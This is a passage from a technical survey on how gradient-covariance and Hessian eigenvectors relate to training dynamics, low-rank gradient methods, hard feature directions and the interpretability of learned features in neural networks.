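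### Nearest tests with the G-matrix

No one appears to have repeated the projection test with the leading eigenvectors of G. The result should be much the same as with those of the Hessian H where the leading subspaces of the two matrices nearly coincide. The test would be more informative in a network with batch normalisation, where Liao and Kyrillidis found that the class structure of the gradients overlapped less with the leading subspace of H.

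The faster version of *BSFA* doesn't use the Hessian. It applies principal component analysis to a window of recent updates to find the directions in which they vary most. This resembles using the gradient covariance, but it averages over time and batches rather than over single examples. In a transformer on SST2, the resulting plane almost contained the two leading Hessian eigenvectors. Damping the update in this plane gave nearly the same training curve as damping it in the Hessian's leading subspace.

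*BSFA* also proves that this recovery works for gradient descent on a quadratic loss if the steep components oscillate and either grow or shrink more slowly than the flat ones. The valley at $\eta=0.002$ barely meets this condition. The method can find the steep directions because the weights oscillate along them.

Dimlioglu and colleagues use disagreement between workers instead. For $M$ workers that each take $\tau$ steps between averages, the covariance of a worker's deviation from the average is approximately

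$$\eta^2\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\sum_{q=0}^{\tau-1}(I-\eta H)^q\,\Sigma_b\,(I-\eta H)^q,$$

where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the batch-gradient noise. For randomly drawn batches, this is proportional to the gradient covariance $\Sigma$. If $\tau=1$, the deviations have the same leading directions as $\Sigma$, which nearly coincides with G when the mean gradient is small.

With four workers and $\tau=5$, the span of recent deviations captured a substantial part of the gradient's component in the Hessian's leading subspace. The span had up to 48 dimensions, compared with ten leading directions, so the two subspaces matched less closely than this may suggest. In preliminary experiments, suppressing the update within this span and amplifying the rest could speed up training, roughly as Song and colleagues' result would predict for G.

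### Low-rank gradient training

*GaLore* (2024), a popular way to save memory when training language models, keeps only the leading singular directions of each layer's gradient, and the models still learn. This seems to contradict the view that these directions carry oscillation rather than progress.

Let $D$ be the gradient of one layer's $m\times n$ weight matrix, with $m\le n$. Every few hundred steps, the method computes a singular value decomposition of $D$ and puts the $r$ leading left singular vectors into a matrix $P$. Adam runs on the smaller matrix $P^\top D$, and the method multiplies Adam's output by $P$ to get an update for the whole layer. Adam therefore stores $2rn$ numbers for its two running averages instead of $2mn$.

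These singular directions aren't eigenvectors of G. In parameter space, $D$ is a single vector, so its outer product with itself has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The decomposition splits this vector into pieces according to the layer's rows and columns. G is built from the gradients of individual examples, which are already averaged together in $D$.

The retained subspace is also large enough to include both steep and flat directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=1024$, it has about 4.2 million dimensions, a quarter of the total. In *GaLore 2*, Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this rank to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and reached a final validation loss comparable to that of 8-bit Adam. They recomputed the subspace every 500 steps and warn that the loss is likely to stop falling if training stays in one subspace for too long. Their result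 therefore doesn't show that learning fits in a fixed set of leading directions.

If the leading singular directions were essential, random ones should do much worse. Su and colleagues found that they did, across several model sizes. But in *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla, 2025), random subspaces matched or slightly beat carefully tracked ones on a model of 1 billion parameters after two corrections. One rotates Adam's running averages into each new subspace, and the other adds back a rescaled version of the gradient that the projection discards. Without the corrections, tracking the subspace gave the lowest loss, so the two findings may well be compatible. The second correction also lets the updates leave the subspace, so the result is weak evidence that any random subspace is enough.

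Rajabi and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient lies in the leading singular directions. At rank 1,024, the retained part levelled off at 70% to 80% of the gradient's length. Because the retained and discarded parts are perpendicular, the discarded part is still 60% to 71% of the full length. At rank 256, the retained part was only 40% to 50% of the full length. *Fira* (2024) argues that losing the discarded part hurts performance.

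Noise causes a problem similar to the one in the valley. *SubTrack++* (2025) notes that the decomposition of a single gradient is sensitive to noise and that the gradient's subspace isn't always stable. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) argues that noise can outweigh the true gradient near a minimum, so the leading singular directions mostly capture noise. It proposes switching to random projections, which don't favor the noisiest directions, and proves that training with them converges. The choice of random projection also matters. In *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026), structured random subspaces often gave better accuracy than ordinary low-rank baselines when fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large.

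## The view that gradients and curvature govern different stages of learning

Researchers disagree about whether training follows the leading directions or only oscillates along them, but they mostly agree that G and H have roughly the same leading directions. Two recent groups of results cast doubt on that similarity. In a simple classifier, G and H reveal the classes at different noise levels and sample sizes. Some two-layer networks learn one set of directions from the gradient early in training, and seem to learn a second set only once negative curvature appears.

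### Two sets of weights on the same data

In *Local geometry*, Ben Arous and colleagues return to the Gaussian mixture and its single-layer classifier. Their earlier theorems needed small noise and many test examples. The new ones give exact spectra for any fixed signal-to-noise parameter $\lambda$ and any fixed ratio $\phi=n/d$ of test examples to dimensions, in the limit where both numbers grow. For the block that belongs to class $c$, both matrices have the form

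$$\frac1n ADA^\top=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where the columns of $A$ are the examples and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per example. As before, the weight is $D_i=p_c(x_i)(1-p_c(x_i))$ in H and $D_i=(y_{i,c}-p_c(x_i))^2$ in G. Every difference between the two spectra comes from these weights.

The weights depend on the data through $p_c(x_i)$, so the textbook results for independent weights don't directly apply. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this dependence doesn't affect the bulk, which has the same shape as it would for pure noise with independent weights drawn from the same distribution. The dependence can affect the outliers, which are the solutions of a small determinant equation. With $k$ classes, the determinant has at most $2k$ rows, and its entries depend on the classifier only through the summary statistics.

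### When each class becomes visible

The equations are easiest to solve when all the classifier's weights are zero, the $k$ classes are equally common and their means are orthonormal. Every predicted probability is then $1/k$, so all examples of class $l$ have the same weight, $f_l$. In H, $f_l$ is $(k-1)/k^2$ for every class. In G, $f_l$ is $(k-1)^2/k^2$ for the block's own class and $1/k^2$ for the others.

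One can rearrange the published equations into a single rule for both matrices. Define

$$T_l=\frac{s f_l}{1-s f_l},$$

and pick the smallest $s>0$ for which $\phi$ times the average of $T_l^2$ over the classes equals 1. This value of $s$ corresponds to the upper edge of the bulk. The mean of class $l$ then produces an outlier above the bulk if

$$\lambda>\frac{k}{\phi\,T_l}.$$

For H, all the $T_l$ equal $1/\sqrt\phi$, so all $k$ outliers appear together, and the rule gives the threshold that Ben Arous and colleagues state, $\lambda>k/\sqrt\phi$. In G, the block's own class has a larger weight and therefore a larger $T_l$, so its outlier appears before the others. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that G has these two separate transitions, and their simulations with three classes and $\phi=4$ show them. They don't give numerical values, but solving the equations yields the following.

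| At zero weights | Own class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| H, three classes, $\phi=4$: smallest $\lambda$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| G, three classes, $\phi=4$: smallest $\lambda$ | 0.89 | 5.8 |
| H, ten classes, $\lambda=10$: smallest $\phi$ | 1 | 1 |
| G, ten classes, $\lambda=10$: smallest $\phi$ | 0.1 | about 810 |

The ten-class rows use the noise level from the earlier simulation, which had 1,000 dimensions. At that level, the block's own class starts to show in G with 100 test examples and in H with 1,000. The other nine classes take about 810,000 examples to show in G. With any ordinary test set, one of the ten leading eigenvectors of G at zero weights would therefore point partly along a class mean, and the other nine would be mostly noise.

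The small contributions of the other nine class means are so hard to see because the block's own examples have 81 times the weight of the others. Although these examples make up only a tenth of the data, random variation in their noise spreads out the bulk enough to hide those contributions.

The outlier eigenvectors of H don't align fully with the class means as soon as $\lambda$ passes the threshold. With three classes, $\phi=4$ and $\lambda=3$, $\lambda$ is twice the threshold of 1.5 for H. The bulk of H ends at 0.167 and the outliers are at 0.185, but the outliers' eigenvectors have an alignment of only 0.77 with the span of the class means.

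If the classifier starts with random weight vectors of length about 1, H can have up to $k$ extra outliers. Ben Arous and colleagues call these outliers spurious because their eigenvectors correlate with the random weight vectors and are perpendicular to every class mean. A weight vector can therefore align with an outlier eigenvector before the classifier has learned anything, which could mislead alignment experiments.

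Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that at any fixed summary statistics, both matrices have at least one outlier once $\lambda$ is large enough. They couldn't prove the converse, that enough noise always removes the outliers. More noise widens the bulk of the data matrix, but it also pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the weights in $D$. These effects oppose each other, so outliers could conceivably disappear and come back as noise grows.

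### The first steps of training

At zero weights, all the class means have the same eigenvalue in H, and training separates these eigenvalues. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for small learning rates and $\lambda$ above the threshold, one outlier rises in the first small fraction of $n$ steps, the other $k-1$ fall, and the bulk does not change to first order. The rising outlier's eigenvector turns towards the mean of the class that the block's weight vector is learning to detect.

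The outliers split because $p(1-p)$ increases with $p$ up to one half. As $w_c$ learns, $p_c$ rises above $1/k$ on the examples of class $c$ and falls below it on the rest, so the examples of class $c$ gain weight in H and the others lose it. The bulk doesn't move at first because the gain and the losses cancel on average. With two classes, $p$ starts at one half, where $p(1-p)$ is flat, so the outliers don't split to first order.

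An outlier can also first appear during training. If $\lambda$ is slightly below the threshold, H may start with no outliers and develop one after a small fraction of $n$ steps. In simulations with three classes and 20,000 dimensions, one outlier had moved away from the other two after $n/5$ steps. The theorems apply to test data, but matrices computed from the training examples looked much the same.

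The published theorem on early splitting covers only H. In G, the own-class outlier is already separate at the start of training, and the weights behave differently from those in H. On examples of class $c$, the weight $(1-p_c)^2$ decreases, and on the other examples $p_c^2$ decreases. All the weights in G therefore shrink on average from the first step, and its bulk should shrink with them.

In this problem, both matrices eventually identify the right class mean. They differ more when the average gradient has no component along the direction to be learned.

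### Directions that the gradient can't find

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies such directions. The inputs $x$ are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, with no clusters. The label depends on $x$ only through its projections onto a small number $k$ of hidden directions, $z=(\theta_1^*\cdot x,\dots,\theta_k^*\cdot x)$, and may also include noise. Such a target is called *multi-index*, or *single-index* if $k=1$. Learning a feature here means that the network's weights become clearly correlated with these directions.

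Some hidden directions can be detected from simple averages. If $y=z^3$, then $z$ tends to be positive when $y$ is, so averaging the inputs with weights $y$ gives a vector that points partly along $\theta^*$. If $y=z^2$, the inputs $x$ and $-x$ have the same label, so every average of this kind is zero in expectation.

Montanari and Wang formalize this distinction. They call a set of hidden directions *hard* if the expected projection onto it is zero given the label and the projections onto all the other hidden directions. The hard subspace is the largest one with this property, and the directions perpendicular to it within the hidden space are *easy*. For a typical function $y=h(z_1,z_2)$ that doesn't change when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are swapped, the direction $(1,1)$ is easy and $(1,-1)$ is hard, because swapping them flips the sign of $z_1-z_2$ but doesn't change the label or $z_1+z_2$. Other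 methods can find many hard directions quickly, so "hard" here doesn't mean computationally intractable.

The network has $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(\theta_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

and only the first-layer weights $\theta_j$ change during training. They start as random unit vectors. Training is full-batch gradient descent, so every step uses the same $n$ examples, and $\phi=n/d$ stays fixed as both grow.

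Each gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each input's coefficient depends on its label and the network's output. At the start of training, these coefficients carry no information about the sign of an input's projection onto a hard direction, so positive and negative projections cancel. Montanari and Wang prove that this cancellation persists, so after any fixed number of steps the network's weights are still nearly perpendicular to every hard direction when $d$ is large. No later processing of the network's weights can recover these directions.

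Gradient descent learns the easy directions within a bounded number of steps, under suitable conditions on the width, step size and activation function. Montanari and Wang note that Dandi, Troiani and colleagues had already proved this.

The class means in the Gaussian mixture resemble easy directions because the average input differs between classes, whereas each label's average input is zero in the XOR clusters, so they resemble hard directions.

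Even if every hidden direction is hard, the weights still change in this first stage. There are only $\phi$ examples per dimension, so the average gradient contains a lot of noise specific to the training set, and the network starts to fit that noise.

### Waiting for negative curvature

After the first stage, the gradient is small and the network is near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. By chance, the weights still have a component of relative size about $1/\sqrt d$ along each hard direction. If the Hessian has an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-h$ that points partly along a hard direction, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement along that eigenvector by $1+\eta h$.

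With $d = 5{,}000$ dimensions, the accidental alignment is about 0.014. If it grew by 5% per step, it would reach 0.5 in 73 steps. At 1% per step, it would take about 360. The delay is roughly proportional to $\log d$, so for large enough $d$ it exceeds any fixed number of steps, as the proof requires.

For a single unit with $a=1$, the Hessian again has the form of weighted data:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell''\,\sigma'(\theta\cdot x_i)^2+\ell'\,\sigma''(\theta\cdot x_i)\Big)x_ix_i^\top,$$

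where $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ are the derivatives of example $i$'s loss with respect to the output (taking $b=0$). For a convex loss, negative curvature can come only from the second term, the residual-weighted remainder.

Suppose $y=z^2$ and the network predicts roughly the same small value for every input. It underestimates $y$ most where $|z|$ is large, so $\ell'$ is most negative there. If $\sigma''$ is positive, those examples contribute the most negative curvature. They also have the largest components along $\theta^*$, so the loss curves downwards more along $\theta^*$ than along other directions. Examples with opposite signs of $z$ cancel in the gradient, but not in the curvature, because $x_ix_i^\top$ is the same for $x_i$ and $-x_i$.

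With a finite training set, noise spreads the bulk and can hide this effect. Montanari and Wang prove that there is a sharp threshold in the number of examples per dimension. Above it, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue below the bulk whose eigenvector has a clear component in the hard subspace. When there are fewer examples than the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such a component. The threshold depends on the step at which one computes the Hessian.

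Unlike the mixture theorems, the proof has to handle weights and a Hessian that depend on the same data. After $t$ steps, gradient descent has used only a limited number of projections of the data matrix. Conditional on those projections, the rest of the matrix can be treated as fresh Gaussian noise. The Hessian is therefore weighted fresh noise plus a correction whose rank depends on $t$, the width and the number of hidden directions, but not on $n$ or $d$. Such a correction can create outliers but can't change the shape of the bulk.

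### One block per hidden unit

A network with $m$ hidden units has a Hessian with $m^2$ blocks. For wide networks with a convex loss, Montanari and Wang show that the lowest eigenvalues depend almost entirely on the $m$ diagonal blocks, one per unit. After multiplying the Hessian by $m$, the remainder's block for unit $j$ is $a_jH_j$, with

$$H_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'(y_i,f(x_i))\,\sigma''(\theta_j\cdot x_i+b_j)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

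The remainder has no other blocks, because the output is a sum over units and each term contains only one $\theta_j$. The Gauss-Newton part connects the units, but it can only raise eigenvalues. Along a direction that changes only one unit's parameters, it contributes about $1/m$. Ignoring it therefore lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most a constant divided by $m$.

Each unit has its own threshold, and the network's predicted threshold is the lowest of them. The argument covers networks with one unit or very many units, but not those with only a few.

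The useful eigenvector is therefore at the opposite end of the spectrum from the one most experiments examine. The outliers that Sagun and colleagues and Papyan counted were large and positive, and came from the Gauss-Newton part. A researcher who keeps only the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues could miss the direction along which the network is about to learn. Descending along the useful eigenvector also removes its negative eigenvalue, so a Hessian computed at the end of training won't have it.

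### A single unit learning a square

Montanari and Wang test the theory on noiseless *phase retrieval*, where $y=(\theta^*\cdot x)^2$ and the task is to find $\theta^*$. This is the only hidden direction, and it is hard. They train one unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth variant of ReLU, using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that.

The theory predicts a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. The best known algorithm needs 0.5, and no method can do better on this problem. That algorithm is a spectral method that weights each $x_ix_i^\top$ by a function of the label and takes the leading eigenvector. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) credits Mondelli and Montanari with finding the 0.5 threshold and the best function.

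The rule for the mixture has a counterpart here that explains the twelvefold gap. For any weights $f_i$, set $T=sf/(1-sf)$ and choose $s$ so that $\phi\,\mathbb E[T^2]=1$. The direction $\theta^*$ produces an outlier above the bulk if

$$\phi\,\mathbb E[T(z^2-1)]>1.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\mathbb E[T(z^2-1)]$ is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E[T^2]}$, because $z^2-1$ has variance 2. Substituting this shows that $\phi$ must exceed one half. To reach that limit, $T$ has to equal $y-1$, which requires weights proportional to $1-1/y$. (For negative outliers of H, one applies the same rule to $-H$.)

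The loss, the activation function and the current output determine the weights that gradient descent uses, and the output depends on a random projection $\theta\cdot x$ that is unrelated to the signal. Montanari and Wang describe the whole process as a spectral method with an unoptimised preprocessing step.

They also computed how the threshold changes during the first steps for GeLU and for Quad, an activation function that is nearly quadratic around zero.

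| Activation | At the random start | After 10 steps | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.0 |
| Quad | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In both cases, the early steps make the hidden direction harder to detect, probably because fitting the training set's noise weakens the link between an example's residual and its $|z|$. The limits are extrapolations from about the first 25 steps.

Montanari and Wang's simulations, with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, agree well with the predictions. They counted a run as successful if the weights reached an alignment of at least 0.5 with $\theta^*$. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 at around 6 examples per dimension for GeLU and 3.6 for Quad. When they started the GeLU unit from the best spectral estimate instead of random weights, it needed only about a fifth as many examples, so most of the data requirement comes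 from the random start.

### Delayed generalisation

The two stages could explain *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. In the first stage, the unit fits noise, so the training loss falls while the test loss stays high. In the second, the weights turn towards $\theta^*$ and the gap between the two losses closes.

Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU unit in 5,000 dimensions with different amounts of data. With 5 examples per dimension, which is below the threshold, the unit never found $\theta^*$. It found $\theta^*$ after about 300 steps with 10 examples per dimension, and after about 100 with 15. With 50, it learned quickly, and training and test loss stayed almost equal throughout. Delayed generalisation is most visible at sample sizes moderately above the threshold, because closer to the threshold the negative eigenvalue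 is barely separate from the bulk and the escape takes very long, while with plenty of data there is little noise to fit.

In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the alignment with $\theta^*$ became almost perfect, but both losses levelled off at about 0.6. A single GeLU unit outputs values close to zero for negative inputs, so it can't represent a square. The unit had learned the right direction but couldn't fit the target, so the loss alone would understate what it had learned.

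This explains one kind of grokking. Researchers first reported grokking on small algorithmic data sets, which are very different from Gaussian inputs with one hidden direction, and Montanari and Wang don't test their explanation on those data sets.

### From the spectrum to the training run

The theorems describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, as the dimension goes to infinity. Then letting the number of steps go to infinity rigorously gives the predicted threshold, assuming the first stage of training converges. Montanari and Wang explicitly state as a hypothesis that over the next $\log d$ or so steps, gradient descent escapes along the negative eigenvector and learns the hard direction.

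The hypothesis is plausible because gradient descent typically escapes a saddle along the direction of most negative curvature. The match between 6.0 and the simulations is good evidence for it, especially since Quad gave a different threshold and the prediction changed accordingly. Exact agreement isn't expected, because the threshold is only 4.35 at the start and the two stages overlap at a few thousand dimensions. A run with slightly too few examples could therefore still follow the negative eigenvector before it disappears.

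There is less evidence for wider networks. With five hidden units, the transition was at about 3.5 examples per dimension. When Montanari and Wang increased the width and the dimension together, up to 12 units and 1,200 dimensions, the transition moved slightly towards larger samples. They found that simulating networks wide enough to test the block-by-block theory would take too much computation, and it is an open question whether the threshold keeps changing with width.

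*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives a similar account using a different approach. For a class of multi-index targets, it describes the training of a two-layer network as a cascade from one saddle to the next, along the leading directions of a matrix that measures correlations between inputs and labels. It also finds that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough, but this doesn't check the difference between 0.5 and 6.0, which is a difference in the constant of proportionality.

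Both theories assume Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, so neither shows that a negative eigenvalue would pick out the useful directions in natural images.

### Can G reveal a hard direction?

For a single unit, G is

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell'\,\sigma'(\theta\cdot x_i)\big)^2\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

The weights in G depend on the labels, which in phase retrieval depend on $|z|$. G can therefore have an outlier along $\theta^*$ even though the mean gradient in that direction is zero, as with the opposing groups of images that Rosenfeld and Risteski found.

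Ben Arous and colleagues give the weights of G for multi-index targets and show that their general theory applies if the target and activation functions are smooth and bounded. They don't compute a threshold for hard directions, and Montanari and Wang don't consider G. For the simplest case, a GeLU unit with zero weights and the Huber loss, evaluating the rule above by numerical integration gives a threshold of about 1.6 examples per dimension for G and 1.3 for the negative outlier of H. So at zero weights, G reveals the hard direction with almost as few examples as H does. These figures aren't comparable with 6.0, which applies after a random start and many steps.

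The result is different for the Quad activation function, which has zero slope at zero. Every gradient vanishes at zero weights, so G is the zero matrix. H isn't zero, and the same calculation gives it a threshold of about 2.1, close to the 2.0 that Montanari and Wang computed for a random start. The zero slope is also why G contained no information about the XOR clusters near zero weights.

The top eigenvector of G can also be a direction that the network will never learn. Take a linear model $w\cdot x$ with squared loss, start it at $w=0$ and give it the target $y=z^2$. With unlimited data, G is $\mathbb E[z^6]=15$ along $\theta^*$ and $\mathbb E[z^4]=3$ in every perpendicular direction, so $\theta^*$ is the top eigenvector. But the best linear prediction of $z^2$ from $x$ has $w=0$, so the model is already at its minimum and training does not move the weights. H is the identity matrix.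 The large value of G along $\theta^*$ comes from the labels' dependence on that direction, which H shows this model cannot use.

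## Do the leading directions correspond to features?

All three views leave open whether each leading direction matches a feature that the trained network uses. Papyan traced the Hessian's outliers to averages over classes, but the classes were already known from the labels. The leading directions would be more useful if they revealed properties that the network learned without being given labels for them, such as a frequency in modular arithmetic or a part of speech. Testing this requires a network whose features researchers know from other evidence. It also requires a baseline, because some directions will match a feature by chance if enough are compared.

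### The argument from a perfect minimum

CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, argued that the Hessian's eigenvectors are features if the network fits its training data perfectly. The residuals are then zero, so only the Gauss-Newton part remains. For squared loss and a single output $f$,

$$H_{jk}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

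The derivative of the model's output with respect to each parameter is a function of the input, and averaging the product of two such functions over the data gives an inner product between them. For example, the model $f(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x$ has derivatives 1, $x$ and $\cos x$, which are also the three features it adds up. Each eigenvector of H gives a combination of these functions, and the combinations from different eigenvectors are orthogonal over the training set. The eigenvalue is the combination's mean square. An eigenvalue of zero means that the model has fewer independent features than parameters.

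To put numbers on this, let $x$ take the values $-1$, 0 and 1 equally often. Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.69\\0&0.67&0\\0.69&0&0.53\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.50, 0.67 and 0.03. The eigenvector for 0.67 is $x$ alone. The leading one is 0.81 times the constant plus 0.58 times the cosine, because those two functions overlap on this data. So even in this example, the leading direction is a mixture of the features in the formula.

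A commenter objected that most networks have several outputs, so the second derivative of the loss is a matrix, and you can't pull it out of the sum as a single number. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice has cross terms between outputs, and the commenter agreed that the objection mattered less than it had first seemed. But cross-entropy has such terms, and no finite weights reach a perfect minimum of it.

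The same commenter questioned the definition of a feature. The example is linear in its parameters, so its derivatives are its features, but in a deep network the derivatives depend on the current weights. Calling them features may then be true only by definition. Bushnaq replied that a feature is a function from the input to the activation of some neuron or combination of neurons. He argued that, close to a minimum, a deep network responds to small weight changes like a single linear layer whose inputs are these derivatives. He described the argument as a suggestive hint rather than a derivation.

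Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has since tested a related idea directly. Its method rotates each layer's activations onto their principal components and then aligns them with the singular vectors of the gradients. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the resulting directions fell into groups that matched distinct Fourier frequencies. In language models, the method yielded no interpretable features. Compared with principal components alone, it made the interactions between layers only slightly sparser in a model with a million parameters and no sparser in GPT-2 small. One explanation in the comments is that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so no orthogonal basis can separate them.

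### Why an eigenvector can mix features

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular when their eigenvalues differ, so they can't all match feature directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose half the examples have gradient $a$ and half have gradient $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. Then G has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, with eigenvectors along $a+b$ and $a-b$. The leading eigenvector has a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with each feature direction, although the two eigenvectors together span the same plane as $a$ and $b$.

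Another problem is that when eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate its eigenvectors a lot. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1)$ has its eigenvectors along the axes. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries, a change of about 1%, rotates the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. If the eigenvalues are exactly equal, every direction in the span of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, as in the Hessian block at the start of the ten-class example.

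The eigenvectors also depend on how the parameters are scaled. The two-layer model $abx$ makes the same predictions with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ as with $a=b=1$, but the direction of G's leading eigenvector changes from $(1,1)$ to $(0.01,1)$. In any ReLU network, one can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's predictions. This rescaling changes the eigenvectors of G and H, so they don't depend only on what the network computes.

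Comparing whole subspaces solves the first two problems if the subspace contains all the relevant eigenvectors. It doesn't help with rescaling or with features missing from the leading directions, such as the hard directions that show up as negative eigenvalues of H.

### Eigenvectors over inputs

The tangent kernel makes it easier to compare a direction in parameter space with a feature, which assigns a number to each input. As *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) explains, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters define both a matrix over parameters and a kernel over inputs. If $J$ holds these derivatives, with one row per input, the two are $J^\top J$ and $K=JJ^\top$. They are related in the same way as G and its Gram matrix, so if $v$ is an eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with a non-zero eigenvalue, $Jv$ is an eigenvector of $K$. $Jv$ has one entry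 per input, which shows how much the output on that input changes when the weights move along $v$.

For squared loss, $J^\top J$ is $n$ times the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, so an eigenvector of the kernel describes how moving the weights along a Gauss-Newton eigenvector changes the network's outputs on the data, to first order. G also weights each row of $J$ by its residual. The kernel still changes when the parameters are rescaled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it depends on the chosen inputs, the current weights and the parameterisation.

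*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compared the kernel's leading eigenvectors with features in three trained networks, none of which was in the wide-network limit where the kernel stays fixed.

One network had a single hidden layer of 512 units with a quadratic activation and learned to add two numbers modulo 29. Earlier work had established that the first layer of such a network computes sine and cosine waves of each number, and the second layer uses waves of their sum. With 14 frequencies, each family of waves has 28 dimensions. The kernel's spectrum had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, with a sharp drop after each. Lin measured the match between a block and a family as the sum of squared cosines, which is 28 if the block contains the whole family. The sum was 27.54 for the block with the larger eigenvalues and the waves of the first number, 26.53 for the block with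 the smaller eigenvalues and the waves of the sum, and about 1.8 for random vectors.

The block that matched waves of the single numbers existed before training. At initialisation, the first layer's part of the kernel contains the inner product of the two inputs, which is zero unless they have a number in common. This symmetry alone makes waves approximate eigenvectors. Lin suggests that one could have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialisation. But that kernel doesn't involve the labels, so the same block would appear for a network about to memorise random answers. The match with waves of the sum is better evidence of learning. It started small and rose fastest around the time the network began to generalise, so it tracks learning but doesn't predict it.

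A one-layer transformer was a harder test, because it uses only a few frequencies, which differ between random seeds and so can't be determined from the inputs alone. In the run that Lin reports in detail, the network used two frequencies, and the corresponding waves spanned four dimensions. The top five eigenvectors of single-layer kernels scored 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, against about 0.15 for random vectors. For the last layer, though, the kernel contains only the inner products between its input activations, so the method amounts to principal component analysis (PCA) of those activations without subtracting the mean.

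Lin compared kernel eigenvectors with a PCA baseline in Gemma-3-270M, a language model from Google. The data were 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. The features were 14 grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, labelled by a separate program. Lin took 25 kernel eigenvectors and 25 principal components from each of 18 layers, chose the best match for each property on half the data, and tested it on the other half. The measure was the chance that a passage with the property scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

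The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties, by 0.03 on average. It scored 0.994 against PCA's 0.964 for nouns and 0.80 against 0.72 for plurals, but PCA did better for the third person. The comparison may favour the kernel, since its eigenvectors come from derivatives of the output and the properties describe the predicted word. Lin also stresses that the results are correlational, since no experiment tested whether changing the model along these directions changes its behaviour.

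### Sparse directions from per-example gradients

If each example uses only a few features, we can look for feature directions without requiring them to be perpendicular. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) did this with per-example gradients in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. The leading eigenvectors of G are the directions that best reconstruct all the per-example gradients on average. Their method instead learns a set of directions such that any one gradient can be reconstructed from a few of them. In the example with $a$ and $b$ at 60 degrees, each gradient needs one direction if the set consists of $a$ and $b$, but two if it consists of the eigenvectors, so a sparse method should favor $a$ and $b$.

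For each example, they take the gradient of the difference between the network's output on that example and its output on another, randomly chosen example, so their gradients, unlike those in G, don't use labels. They also restrict each direction to a low-rank form to reduce computation.

Tests on toy networks compared the method's results with known answers. One network computed ten outputs as linear combinations of ten inputs through only five hidden units, so the computations had to share weights. The method found ten directions, each corresponding to one input, and the coefficients derived from them matched the true ones with $r^2=0.92$. In another network, thirty inputs were active in six groups of five, and the method found one direction per group even when it was allowed eight directions. In a network that squared each of its five inputs, moving the weights along one direction mainly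 changed the corresponding output, even for fairly large moves.

The results on real networks are much weaker evidence. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model into 100 directions. Many seemed to correspond to grammar or common phrases, such as the words that follow "once upon a time". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and they judged the directions by eye, without comparing them with the eigenvectors of G or with random directions. In an image classifier the error was 23%, but 40% of the directions were never active. In every case, the method describes a network after training.

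Other methods split the weights instead of the gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) builds on a method that looks for simple components that add up to the trained weights, with only a few mattering on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that this assumes less about how a network computes than training a wider replacement model does, because any combination of the components is a valid setting of the original weights. The components still need testing, but this property makes them easier to test by intervention than the parts of a replacement model.

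### Shared computation and memorised text

A match between a direction and a feature doesn't show that the network uses the direction. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks use particular directions by removing them. They asked whether curvature separates computation that many inputs share from the recitation of memorised examples, and did not look for individual features.

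Their matrix was an approximation to the Fisher information of a single weight matrix $W$, known as K-FAC. It is the Kronecker product of two small matrices: the second moment of the activations entering the layer and the second moment of the gradients at its output. Each eigenvector is the outer product of an eigenvector $u_i$ of the gradient matrix and an eigenvector $v_j$ of the activation matrix, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. One can therefore write

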